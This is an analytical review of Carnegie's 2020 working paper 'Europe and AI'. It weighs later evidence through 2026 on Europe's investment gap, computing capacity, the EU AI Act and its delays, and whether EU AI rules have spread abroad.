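# Carnegie's 2020 paper "Europe and AI: Leading, Lagging Behind, or Carving Its Own Way?"

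## What the 2020 paper asked and how it went about it

*Europe and AI: Leading, Lagging Behind, or Carving Its Own Way?* is a working paper on European policy towards artificial intelligence by Erik Brattberg, Raluca Csernatoni and Venesa Rugova, published on 9 July 2020 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Their central conclusion was that Europe was behind the United States and China on many of the main measures of AI competitiveness, was ahead of both on regulation, and could not become a leader through regulation alone. They therefore wanted Europe to catch up on research, investment, data and adoption while making use of its head start in writing rules.

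Brattberg directed Carnegie's Europe Program in Washington, and Rugova was its research assistant. The program works with Carnegie Europe, the endowment's centre in Brussels, where Csernatoni was a visiting researcher specialising in defence and disruptive technologies. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so the judgements are the authors' own. Part of the argument about ethics and regulation goes back to *An Ambitious Agenda or Big Words?*, a policy brief that Csernatoni (2019) wrote for the Egmont Institute in Brussels eight months before the paper.

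### Europe in the first half of 2020

Before Ursula von der Leyen took office as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, she promised to put forward AI legislation within her first hundred days. On the eightieth day, 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a white paper, a document that sets out policy options for consultation. The consultation ran until 31 May, and the Commission planned to propose a legal framework in December. So when Carnegie published its paper, the EU had no AI law or draft of one.

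Funding was also uncertain because governments were still negotiating the EU budget for 2021 to 2027. The Commission wanted 9.2 billion euros for its Digital Europe programme and 100 billion for research and innovation of all kinds. Brattberg and colleagues could not tell how much of this would survive the pandemic, although the Commission had named AI among the areas needing more investment in the recovery. Britain had left the EU, taking with it London, which the authors considered Europe's most important AI hub, and the two sides had not yet agreed on a trade deal. The Trump administration had just issued ten principles meant to keep AI regulation light and was urging its European allies not to overregulate.

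### The white paper's two ecosystems

*Europe and AI* examines the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) more closely than any other policy document. In the white paper, the Commission set out to speed up the use of AI and to limit its risks, and it proposed an "ecosystem" for each aim. The white paper later led to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

The Commission's spending proposals made up the ecosystem of excellence. It wanted public and private investment in AI in the EU to total more than 20 billion euros a year over the following decade. It proposed new testing sites, university networks that could attract leading scientists, a "lighthouse" research centre to coordinate Europe's scattered institutes, and a 100-million-euro pilot scheme to buy stakes in innovative AI ventures. It also wanted hospitals, transport operators and public administrations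 to start buying AI quickly.

The ecosystem of trust was the legal side, in which the Commission proposed binding duties only for high-risk AI. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it operated in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use was also risky. A flawed hospital appointment system would therefore not be subject to the new duties, because booking appointments is not a risky use. Some uses would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission's examples were recruitment, decisions that affect workers' rights, and intrusive surveillance such as remote facial recognition.

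High-risk AI would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and pass an assessment before going on sale. These duties would apply to any company offering such AI in the EU, wherever it was based. For all other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary label, whose requirements would bind any company that chose to use it. Existing laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety would continue to apply to all AI.

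Brattberg and colleagues complained that the Commission had not clearly defined high-risk AI. This seems only half right, because the two-part test is fairly clear as a rule, though the Commission left the full list of sectors to the future law and kept the list of exceptions open. Their more fundamental complaint was that it is not entirely clear how the two ecosystems relate. The Commission's answer was that lack of trust is one of the main things holding back the use of AI, so rules that create trust will speed it up. But it offered no evidence of how large this effect might be, even though much of the European strategy depends on it.

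These rules were meant to produce "trustworthy AI". The term came from a group of 52 experts whom the Commission had appointed in 2018. Their non-binding guidelines of April 2019 define it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and add seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. In the 2019 brief, Csernatoni had described the commercial hope behind the term. If customers came to prefer products built to high ethical standards, European makers would gain an edge over American and Chinese ones, and trustworthy AI would become the "silver bullet" with which Europe catches up. Csernatoni also questioned in the brief whether such products would sell in a field full of aggressive startups.

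The European Commission stated at the outset that its white paper did not address military AI. "Europe and AI: Leading, Lagging Behind, or Carving Its Own Way?" noted this omission and made defence the subject of its last recommendation.

### How the authors went about it

"Europe and AI" asked whether existing national and European strategies and funding were enough for Europe to seize the opportunities of AI, a narrower question than the one in its title.

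Brattberg and colleagues began by comparing Europe with the United States and China on market share, investment and innovation, and regulation. Their figures, on such things as startups, patents and venture capital, come from consultancies, industry groups, press reports, and public bodies such as the European Commission and the European Patent Office. They warn that investment totals are hard to compare because analysts define AI differently. They also use "Europe" inconsistently without flagging it, sometimes including Britain, as in the count of startups, and sometimes meaning only the EU.

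The paper's comparison of regulation included figures, such as American research budgets and Chinese industry targets, that do not measure regulation. It set the EU's privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), ethics guidelines and white paper beside the American principles and China's state plans, and judged that the EU fared better. That may well have been correct, but the only binding law among the European measures was the GDPR, which governs personal data. Europe's lead in rules specifically for AI in July 2020 therefore consisted of guidelines and plans.

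The authors most often attribute Europe's weakness to the incomplete digital single market, the EU's project of removing national barriers to digital trade, services and data flows. The Commission launched its strategy for this in 2015, and by February 2019 the EU institutions had agreed on 28 of the 30 planned legislative initiatives, but barriers to cross-border data flows remained. The authors argue that completing the market would let European companies reach more customers and grow, and would make Europe more attractive to foreign investors.

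They then reviewed the AI strategies of seven countries (Czechia, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom), looking at government investment, private innovation, links between the public and private sectors, and regulation and ethics. The strategies barely shared a definition of AI, and the authors doubted that they added up to a coherent European approach. An assessment of EU policy followed, covering research funding, the expert group and the white paper. The paper closes with eleven recommendations to the EU and its member states:

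- complete the digital single market;
- weigh technological sovereignty against the benefits of global supply chains;
- lead in setting standards and regulations;
- earn citizens' trust in AI, particularly where governments use it;
- support research, startups and talent across Europe;
- bring the national AI strategies into line with one another;
- protect dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses;
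- keep cooperating closely with Britain;
- deepen the dialogue with the United States;
- take the discussion of AI ethics to other countries and international bodies;
- treat AI as part of Europe's strategic autonomy, its capacity to act for itself in security and defence.

Brattberg and colleagues don't estimate the cost of any of these recommendations and mostly don't rank them, though they treat the digital single market as a precondition for much of the rest. Some of the recommendations are also in tension with each other. For example, they say the EU should lead on regulation but "tread lightly" on low-risk uses, where they think self-regulation by companies might work better.

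### Where the title's three answers appear

No part of the paper takes the title's three options in turn, so a reader has to pick them out of the argument.

The authors explain "lagging behind" most clearly in their conclusions, where they describe a "vicious cycle" that could be hard to break. If the EU keeps trailing in the development and use of AI, researchers will go elsewhere, which will slow development and adoption further and give more researchers a reason to leave. This is a stronger claim than saying Europe was behind in 2020, because it implies that the gap would widen even if no one made a new mistake.

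"Leading" appears in the recommendation on standards, where Brattberg and colleagues write that "the real race is for setting regulations, guidelines, and best practices" rather than for deploying the technology. By this definition, Europe could lead without owning the best AI companies, provided that others adopt its rules. The authors had in mind the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and used the GDPR as their example.

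"Carving its own way" corresponds to AI "made in Europe", a slogan the Commission had been using since 2018 for AI that respects human rights and democratic principles and differs from foreign products for that reason. This is easy to confuse with leading, because both rely heavily on regulation, but only leading requires other countries or foreign companies to adopt Europe's rules.

The idea of Europe going its own way also involves digital, or technological, sovereignty, which is Europe's ability to make its own choices about technology without depending on foreign suppliers. In February 2020, von der Leyen had described it as the ability to make choices based on Europe's own values and rules. Brattberg and colleagues sometimes used the term more modestly, to mean that European users should have more choice and control over the products they use. They were wary of taking sovereignty too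 far and advised against a "third way" between the United States and China.

The paper models no scenarios and gives no probabilities. Most of its statements about Europe's future are conditional (if Europe continues to lag, talent may leave) or hedged with "could" and "might". It repeats a McKinsey estimate that AI could add as much as 13 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, but it gives no dates for changes in Europe's own position and warns only that the window for a distinctive European approach was "closing fast". Nobody can therefore score it as a forecast, and the three trajectories are an interpretation of its arguments. Later events can still show whether the mechanisms behind those trajectories, such as the loss of researchers or the spread of EU rules, worked as the authors expected.

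### What the paper leaves out

Each AI system in the paper's examples does one job: recognising faces, driving cars, screening for breast cancer, or helping Estonian police decide where to send officers to direct traffic. The body text does not discuss general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks.

In May 2020, weeks before the Carnegie paper came out, OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. Users could give it a new task by describing it in words or adding a few examples, with no retraining. Three policy researchers could not reasonably be expected to absorb this in a few weeks, but the gap affects how well their framework has aged. The Commission's test for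 high-risk AI starts from a sector and an intended use, and a model that people can apply to almost anything has no specific sector or intended use. Counts of startups and patents are also a poor guide to who can afford to train such a model.

Brattberg and colleagues mention computing power only in passing. They name it among the things an AI ecosystem needs, and refer to European supercomputing programmes in their account of EU funding and legislation. But they do not compare Europe's chips or data centres with those of the United States and China, and none of their eleven recommendations is about computing capacity. The European Commission had at least given the subject a short section in the white paper, where it proposed spending more than 4 billion euros on supercomputing, quantum computing, and data and cloud infrastructure. The omission is odder because Csernatoni had mentioned Europe's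 gap in supercomputing in the 2019 brief, and had cited a ranking of the United States, China and the EU that put the United States first in hardware, one of its six measures.

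## The case that Europe lags behind the United States and China

To argue that Europe was behind, Brattberg and colleagues relied heavily on figures for startups, investment and companies worth more than $1 billion. The startup figures look fairly good for Europe, but the others look bad.

### The figures in the 2020 paper

The startup count comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 study by the consultancy Roland Berger and the venture capital firm Asgard. They counted 1,393 AI startups in the United States, 769 in Europe and 383 in China. Without Britain's 245, Europe still had 524, 37 percent more than China. Brexit therefore does not change the ranking, but the EU lost its only large hub. The San Francisco area had 596 AI startups, more than all of Europe outside Britain, while Paris had 73 and Berlin 56.

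The paper cites European Commission estimates that AI investment in 2016 was 2.4 to 3.2 billion euros in Europe, 6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and 12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. At the midpoints, North America invested about 5.5 times as much as Europe, and Asia about 2.9 times as much, though the North American ratio could be anywhere from 3.8 to 7.8. In its white paper, the Commission compared the top of the European range with the bottom of the other two, which gives the smallest possible gap. Brattberg and colleagues repeat both the full ranges and the white paper's comparison without pointing this out.

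*Europe and AI* also reports that the EU had 33 startups valued at more than $1 billion, against 151 in the United States and 83 in China. This count covers startups in every field, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. *Artificial Intelligence fit for Europe*, a brief from the Italian think tank I-Com, counts 41 AI companies above that value worldwide in March 2019, of which 18 were American, 17 were Chinese and one was from the EU.

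### Whether startups make Europe a potential major player

Brattberg and colleagues concluded from the startup count that Europe "has the potential to be a major player in AI" if it strengthens its digital single market. This is a lot to infer from a count of companies. Roland Berger excluded corporate research departments, hardware-only companies and acquired startups, so the count leaves out the laboratories of Google and Baidu. It also drew on several national and regional lists of European companies but only one Chinese list, so it may have missed more companies in China.

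The bigger problem is that the startup count gives a tiny company the same weight as a huge one. The United States had 1.8 times as many AI startups as Europe, but North America had about 5.5 times as much investment. That is about three times as much money per startup, although the figures come from different years. The EU had more AI startups than China but only one AI company worth over a billion dollars, while China had 17. Europe seems to have started many AI companies but struggled to grow them.

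European startups were also scarce in some industries where Europe is strong. Only 1 percent worked on cars and 2 percent on energy.

### How the lag could sustain itself

"Europe and AI" attributes Europe's lag partly to its unfinished digital single market, which leaves European startups with fewer customers than their American rivals and keeps them smaller. Small companies attract less capital, and larger foreign companies often buy the successful ones, as happened to Skype and Shazam. Talent is also harder to attract, partly because most German universities cannot match the salaries that top researchers could earn in the United States or China. Slow adoption of AI by European businesses gives researchers another reason to leave.

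The weakest part of this case is probably the claim that fragmented markets keep companies small. Israel has a much smaller home market than France or Germany, yet it had 362 AI startups in 2018. According to I-Com, it attracted 1.04 billion dollars of AI investment that year, not far below the combined 1.26 billion for the five largest EU countries other than Britain. Britain attracted 1.27 billion while in the same single market as France and Germany. Fragmentation may well hurt, but it can't explain these differences.

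Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The figure covers people from all countries, so it doesn't prove that Europeans are staying at home. But it does suggest that the "vicious cycle" described in the Carnegie paper has weakened somewhat, since the most obvious destination is attracting far fewer people.

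### The French and German strategies

France published its AI strategy in March 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron promised 1.5 billion euros of public money by 2022. The strategy focused on health, the environment, transport and defence, and included a timeline and specific policies. Germany followed in November with a plan to spend 3 billion euros by 2025, about 500 million a year. The plan listed twelve areas for action but did not specify the funding for each.

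France and Germany had complementary weaknesses, which would have been a good argument for a joint plan. Brattberg and colleagues thought that France had too few academics working on AI compared with Germany, and that Germany lacked innovation centres like Cambridge or Zurich. Macron spoke of a "European way", but in the same year that the Commission began promoting AI "made in Europe", Chancellor Angela Merkel wanted "Made in Germany" to become a trademark in AI.

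Together the two plans came to less than 1 billion euros a year. Roland Berger reported that the Chinese city of Tianjin was building AI research centres at a cost of 5 billion dollars, roughly the combined value of the two plans. Smaller countries had far less to spend. Estonia set aside at least 10 million euros, and Sweden's government gave its universities about 3.7 million euros to train AI specialists.

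"Europe and AI" raises the concern that European governments had mostly written their AI plans without consulting one another, so nobody was pooling money or building on shared strengths. The paper accepts that countries will have different priorities. Estonia concentrated on public services, and Finland set out to teach the basics of AI to 1 percent of its population, which are sensible choices for small countries.

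### The gap in 2025

The newest comparable figures also come from Stanford HAI, whose "Europe" appears to include Britain.

| 2025 | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $20.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Change from 2024 | +160.2% | +7.2% | +32.2% |
| Private investment in generative AI | $163.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Notable AI models released | 50 | 2 | 30 |

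American private investment was nearly 14 times Europe's, compared with a ratio of about 5.5 for North America in 2016. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Stanford HAI counts private financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than 1.5 million dollars, while the 2016 estimates may cover other kinds of spending. Still, the different definitions probably don't explain most of the change. OpenAI's 40 billion dollar funding round in March 2025 was almost twice as large as Europe's total for the year.

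Europe did better against China, with more private investment even after subtracting Britain's 5.9 billion dollars. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* also puts the EU ahead. But private investment figures leave out much of the Chinese money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state-backed funds put 184 billion dollars into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

The count of notable models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates. The count leaves some models out, but a difference of 30 to 2 is too large for the selection to explain. Europe had more private AI investment than China in 2025, and France, Germany, Italy and Spain alone had 247 newly funded AI companies to China's 161, yet China released 15 times as many notable models. This is further reason to doubt that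 the number of startups is a good guide to who can build the most advanced systems.

Estimates of how fast European AI investment is growing differ widely. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026) reports that venture capital for European AI companies rose from just over 10 billion dollars in 2024 to about 17.5 billion in 2025, an increase of roughly 75 percent. Growth is only 7 percent in Stanford HAI's figures. The two sources roughly agree on 2025 and differ mainly on 2024, so the 2025 level is better established than the growth rate.

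Europe's AI gap is also part of a wider economic gap. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made restoring the EU's competitiveness the central aim of his 2024 report. ERT (2025), a group representing large European companies, used the report to argue that generative AI was crucial for Europe's economy, which was growing more slowly than those of other parts of the world. If Europe is lagging across its whole economy, AI policy alone can fix only part of the problem.

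### The 20-billion-euro target

Whether the EU has met the Commission's target of more than 20 billion euros of AI investment a year depends almost entirely on which investment is counted. Stanford HAI put private investment in Europe in 2025 at the equivalent of about 18 billion euros, or about 13 billion without Britain, so by that measure private investment alone falls short.

But Open Future cites an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that total AI investment in the EU was roughly 257 billion euros in 2023. That is nearly 13 times the target. Research and development made up about 33 billion of it, enough to exceed the target on its own.

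Estimates of public spending are even further apart. The OECD's total includes about 64 billion euros of public money for putting AI to use in a single year. Stanford HAI found only about 3.7 billion dollars of European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, of which Britain accounted for 1.6 billion. The two figures must measure different things. The EU can narrowly miss its target or exceed it many times over depending on the definition, so the target is not much use for judging progress.

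The Commission's AI funding has changed less than its announcements suggest. In April 2026 it advertised 1 billion euros of funding calls to speed up the use of AI. Open Future points out that in December 2018 the Commission had already set a goal of at least 1 billion euros a year, and that the money advertised in 2026 came mainly from existing EU programmes.

### Evidence against a general decline

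Science|Business describes Mistral, a French developer of language models, as a competitive alternative to the leading American and Chinese developers. Mistral did not exist when the Carnegie paper came out, so its success is evidence against the idea that Europe could only fall further behind, although a single company is limited evidence.

The Dutch company ASML is a stronger example. It makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto advanced chips, and few companies are as hard to replace. None of the paper's measures of AI competitiveness would capture this, because they count AI startups, AI investment and young companies, and ASML is an established maker of industrial equipment.

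Europe's research record is mixed. Brattberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Europe published as many AI papers a year as China, but Stanford HAI now ranks China first in publications, citations and patents. Switzerland has more AI researchers and developers per capita than any other country, but it is outside the EU.

Europe seems to be doing better on adoption. Stanford HAI found that organisations' use of AI grew fastest in China and Europe in 2025, and more than half of the European executives in a survey cited by ERT ranked AI among their top technology investments. This weakens the part of the vicious cycle that depends on slow adoption, though European developers gain little when a company adopts an American model.

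### Computing capacity and the envoy's warning

Computing power barely features in the 2020 paper, but it is now central to European AI policy. In September 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) put Europe's share of the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 5 percent. The article reports on a strategy to raise that share to 15 percent by 2030, from a group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, who was in charge of the Commission's AI plans in 2020.

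Tripling Europe's share of world AI computing capacity would be much harder than tripling its capacity, because other countries are building too. If world capacity quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need twelve times what it has now. World capacity will probably grow far more than that, since Stanford HAI found that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The EU has started to build computing infrastructure for AI. Kapoor (2026), in *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, lists 19 "AI factories", computing centres linked to Europe's supercomputers, and expects investment in these and in supercomputing to reach 10 billion euros between 2021 and 2027. In July 2026 the EU launched a call for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Open Future estimated in May 2026 that roughly 20 billion euros was being assembled for them. That is a little under a quarter of the minimum planned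 for Stargate, a single American data-centre project whose backers intend to spend between 100 and 500 billion dollars by 2029.

The economic case for building AI data centres is reasonable. *Tomorrow’s market today*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, calculates that 95 dollars' worth of electricity at Europe's wholesale prices could bring in about 8,540 dollars if it powered the newest AI chips and the owner rented them out at Amazon's list prices. This is revenue before paying for the chips, so it shows little about profit, but it suggests that electricity prices are not the main obstacle. The main obstacle may be getting connected to the grid. Kapoor considers grid capacity the bottleneck and gives the example of a planned German data centre that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households. Cytera (2026), in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, favours public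 support for AI computing but opposes building a "semiconductor fortress".

On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a blueprint that also calls for 15 percent of world computing capacity by 2030. He had planned to report in March but released initial recommendations early because AI was advancing so quickly. He warned that Europe risks falling further behind without immediate action, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), and gave it 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). He wants Europe to concentrate on health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. This choice builds on Europe's existing industries, including some where Roland Berger had found few startups.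 The blueprint is not binding, as The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes, and the Commission has promised only to review it.

### What became of the recommendations

The EU has acted more on supporting a Europe-wide AI ecosystem than on the paper's other recommendations for catching up. Besides the computing centres, the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund in November 2026 to narrow the gap in technology investment. The fund is still a proposal, more than six years after the paper called for easier access to funding.

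Governments have made less progress on aligning their national strategies. France and Germany brought together more than 100 industry representatives to agree on priorities for industrial AI. Inria's *A Report on Advancing Towards a Sovereign and Competitive European AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out the results, which were presented to the two governments in April 2026. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, describes seven areas for action. This is the kind of cooperation Carnegie's paper calls for, but it involves only two countries and consists of proposals. Vestager's group seems to have given up on moving all 27 EU members at once, since it wants an alliance of willing countries to use Europe's strengths in the AI supply chain, especially ASML.

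"Europe and AI" recommended that Europe complete the digital single market "once and for all", but the market is still unfinished. Snabe's blueprint lists simpler rules and better data sharing among the four things Europe needs to speed up its progress in AI.

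## The case that Europe can lead by writing the rules

Europe's shortage of investment and advanced models would matter less if Europe could lead through regulation. Brattberg and colleagues gave two reasons regulation might help, but didn't clearly separate them. One is the Brussels effect, which depends on the size of Europe's market, and the other is the hope that customers will prefer trustworthy European products.

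If American companies built all their products to European rules, those products would be as trustworthy as European ones, and European companies would lose the advantage the rules were supposed to give them. So the EU could become the world's AI regulator without European companies selling any more AI.

### Why EU rules sometimes spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" and set out the conditions for it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied them to the AI Act while it was still a draft. The conditions are:

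- a large market, so that companies would rather comply than leave;
- regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write and enforce workable rules;
- rules stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise foreign companies would have nothing to change;
- inelasticity, meaning that companies can't easily shift their business to other markets and that customers keep buying even if compliance raises prices;
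- non-divisibility, meaning that one compliant product for the whole world costs less than separate versions.

Non-divisibility probably varies most from one AI rule to another. If a rule affects how a company trains a model, the company may need two sets of technology from an early stage to offer a separate European version. A notice telling users they are talking to a chatbot is much easier to switch on in one country and off in another.

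Lawyers call the effect of EU rules abroad *de facto* when companies apply them worldwide for their own convenience, and *de jure* when other governments copy them. The GDPR had both effects. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion piece sympathetic to the Act, notes that multinationals mostly found it more efficient to use GDPR-style standards everywhere than to manage different privacy rules in different countries.

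EU law can also apply directly to foreign companies that do business in Europe. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts this as a Brussels effect too, but this is much weaker evidence of leadership, because an American company that follows the AI Act only in Europe is just obeying the law there.

### The paper's own doubts

Brattberg and colleagues thought the comparison with the GDPR might not hold for AI, which was still emerging, and that rules made in advance could stifle innovation. They also worried that the GDPR's tight restrictions on personal data could leave European companies with less data for training AI. If legal difficulties made AI more expensive to use at an early stage, adoption in Europe could fall further behind.

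"Europe and AI" presented the same law as a model for leading and as one reason Europe might lag. It called for a "careful balance" but didn't say where that balance lay. It took a firmer position on voluntary ethics guidelines, arguing that they were unlikely to work because self-regulation had already failed to protect privacy.

### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a regulation. As *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains, this type of EU law binds governments and companies without each country having to pass its own version. The choice fitted the Carnegie paper's concern about the single market, since several governments had been considering their own AI rules, which could have created new barriers inside Europe.

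The proposal banned a few uses of AI and put strict duties on high-risk AI, a category that Siegmann and Anderljung reported would cover an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. It also required companies to tell people when they were dealing with certain kinds of AI. It did not class general-purpose models as high-risk. The EU added separate rules for these models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made them famous. These rules apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for. Developers must document their models and adopt a copyright policy, and those with the most advanced models must also manage "systemic risks".

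The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in phases. It covers foreign companies if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use their AI's output. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the AI Act applied, the Commission proposed amending it. The resulting Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Many of the high-risk duties had been due to start six days later.

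| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on sale had until December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and border control | August 2026 | December 2027 |
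| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The official reason for the delay, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was that the necessary standards and support measures had to be in place first. The Act sets requirements such as accuracy and robustness only in general terms. Technical standards are supposed to turn these into specifications that engineers can test, and a company that follows the official European standards can presume it complies with the law. Without standards, each company would have to work out for itself what counts as accurate enough.

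Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Omnibus gained time without fixing the Act's underlying problem, its excessive demands on high-risk AI. This seems fair about the high-risk duties, since the Omnibus mainly changed their dates. But it also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

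### How the Act compares with the paper's advice

The Act follows the 2020 paper's advice to "tread lightly" on low-risk AI by imposing no new duties on most of it. It also lists the uses and product laws that determine whether AI is high-risk, which addresses the complaint that the Commission had not clearly defined the term.

It did less well on two other requests. Brattberg and colleagues wanted new rules to avoid unnecessary overlap with the GDPR. But a developer who wants to check whether a hiring system discriminates by ethnicity may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. The change on bias detection eases this conflict only for that purpose, so it does little about Brattberg and colleagues' larger worry that Europe would have too little training data.

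They also wanted rules that were "enforceable, applicable". The EU's AI law does not yet meet that test, because it has to wait for its own technical standards. Their doubts about regulating in advance also look justified. The EU wrote detailed duties for high-risk AI and then postponed them, but had to add rules for general-purpose models and nudification apps after the problems became obvious.

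### Whether companies are following the rules outside Europe

The general-purpose code of practice is a voluntary set of commitments that helps developers show they comply with the Act. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming the code restricts innovation, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are also not on the list.

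The list of signatories is a good result for the EU because it includes most of the leading American developers. But the companies had strong reasons to sign that are unrelated to the rest of the world. They must obey the Act in Europe anyway, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act, and the European Commission says Meta signed a separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content.

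The code could still have effects outside Europe because general-purpose models are hard to split into regional versions. If the EU leads a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, users elsewhere get the same tested model. Watermarks may spread this way too. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models to comply with the Act. Amy Worley, a data protection consultant, told Axios that the Act's transparency notices have already spread and that watermarks can help companies defend themselves in court.

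Broader evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the public disclosures of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent of them had an AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those cited the EU AI Act. Hajdari (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. That is roughly 96 companies, about 3 percent of the sample, which suggests a smaller Brussels effect than the 47 percent figure does alone.

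Hajdari says these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but any that sell AI in the EU, or whose systems produce output used there, do. Mentioning a law is also easier than changing a product. Only 12.4 percent of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

Some evidence points against this case. The Brussels Times reports that American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making separate versions for Europe. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) concludes that the effect is less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media.

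Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies, especially large American ones with high-risk AI, would offer some EU-compliant products in other markets. They thought this particularly likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Nobody can test these predictions properly before the high-risk duties start. They saw only a "modest chance" that companies would also label AI-generated content outside Europe, but so far labelling seems to be one of the areas where the EU is having the most influence.

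### Whether governments are copying the Act

Governments have copied the Act less than the EU might have hoped. South Korea has the clearest example of a comparable law. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect in January 2026. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk AI, and requires companies to label generative AI. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, so it lacks the large fines that make the EU's Act costly to ignore.

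Brazil's bill follows the AI Act more closely. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes it as modelled on the Act. The Senate approved the bill unanimously in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies did not hold the vote planned for 27 May 2026 and had set no new date by late August, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after that year's elections.

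CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Canada and Brazil as the major economies that came closest to the EU's approach. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

The US state of Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The replacement, due to start in January 2027, drops the high-risk category. It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools influence important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies no longer have a general duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

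Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says growing concern about overregulation was behind the repeal, and lists the EU's decision to delay its own Act as one sign of that concern. The EU institutions agreed on the delay in the same month as the repeal, so that agreement can't have been the main cause. A federal lawsuit and a Trump administration order against state AI laws, both described in Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, were probably more important. Still, it is harder for the EU to persuade others to adopt its law while postponing it at home.

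Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to adopt parts of the EU's rules, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States. South Korea's law fits the general prediction, but similar proposals in Brazil and Colorado got far without becoming working laws. CEPA suggests that a single AI failure that made headlines, such as a death caused by a self-driving car, could later lead politicians to use the European law as a template.

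### Whether trust wins customers

The commercial argument for trustworthy AI has much less evidence behind it than the Brussels effect does. Brattberg and colleagues cited no sales figures or surveys showing that customers chose an AI product because it met higher ethical standards. The sources on the AI Act's first two years contain none either, so the argument remains untested.

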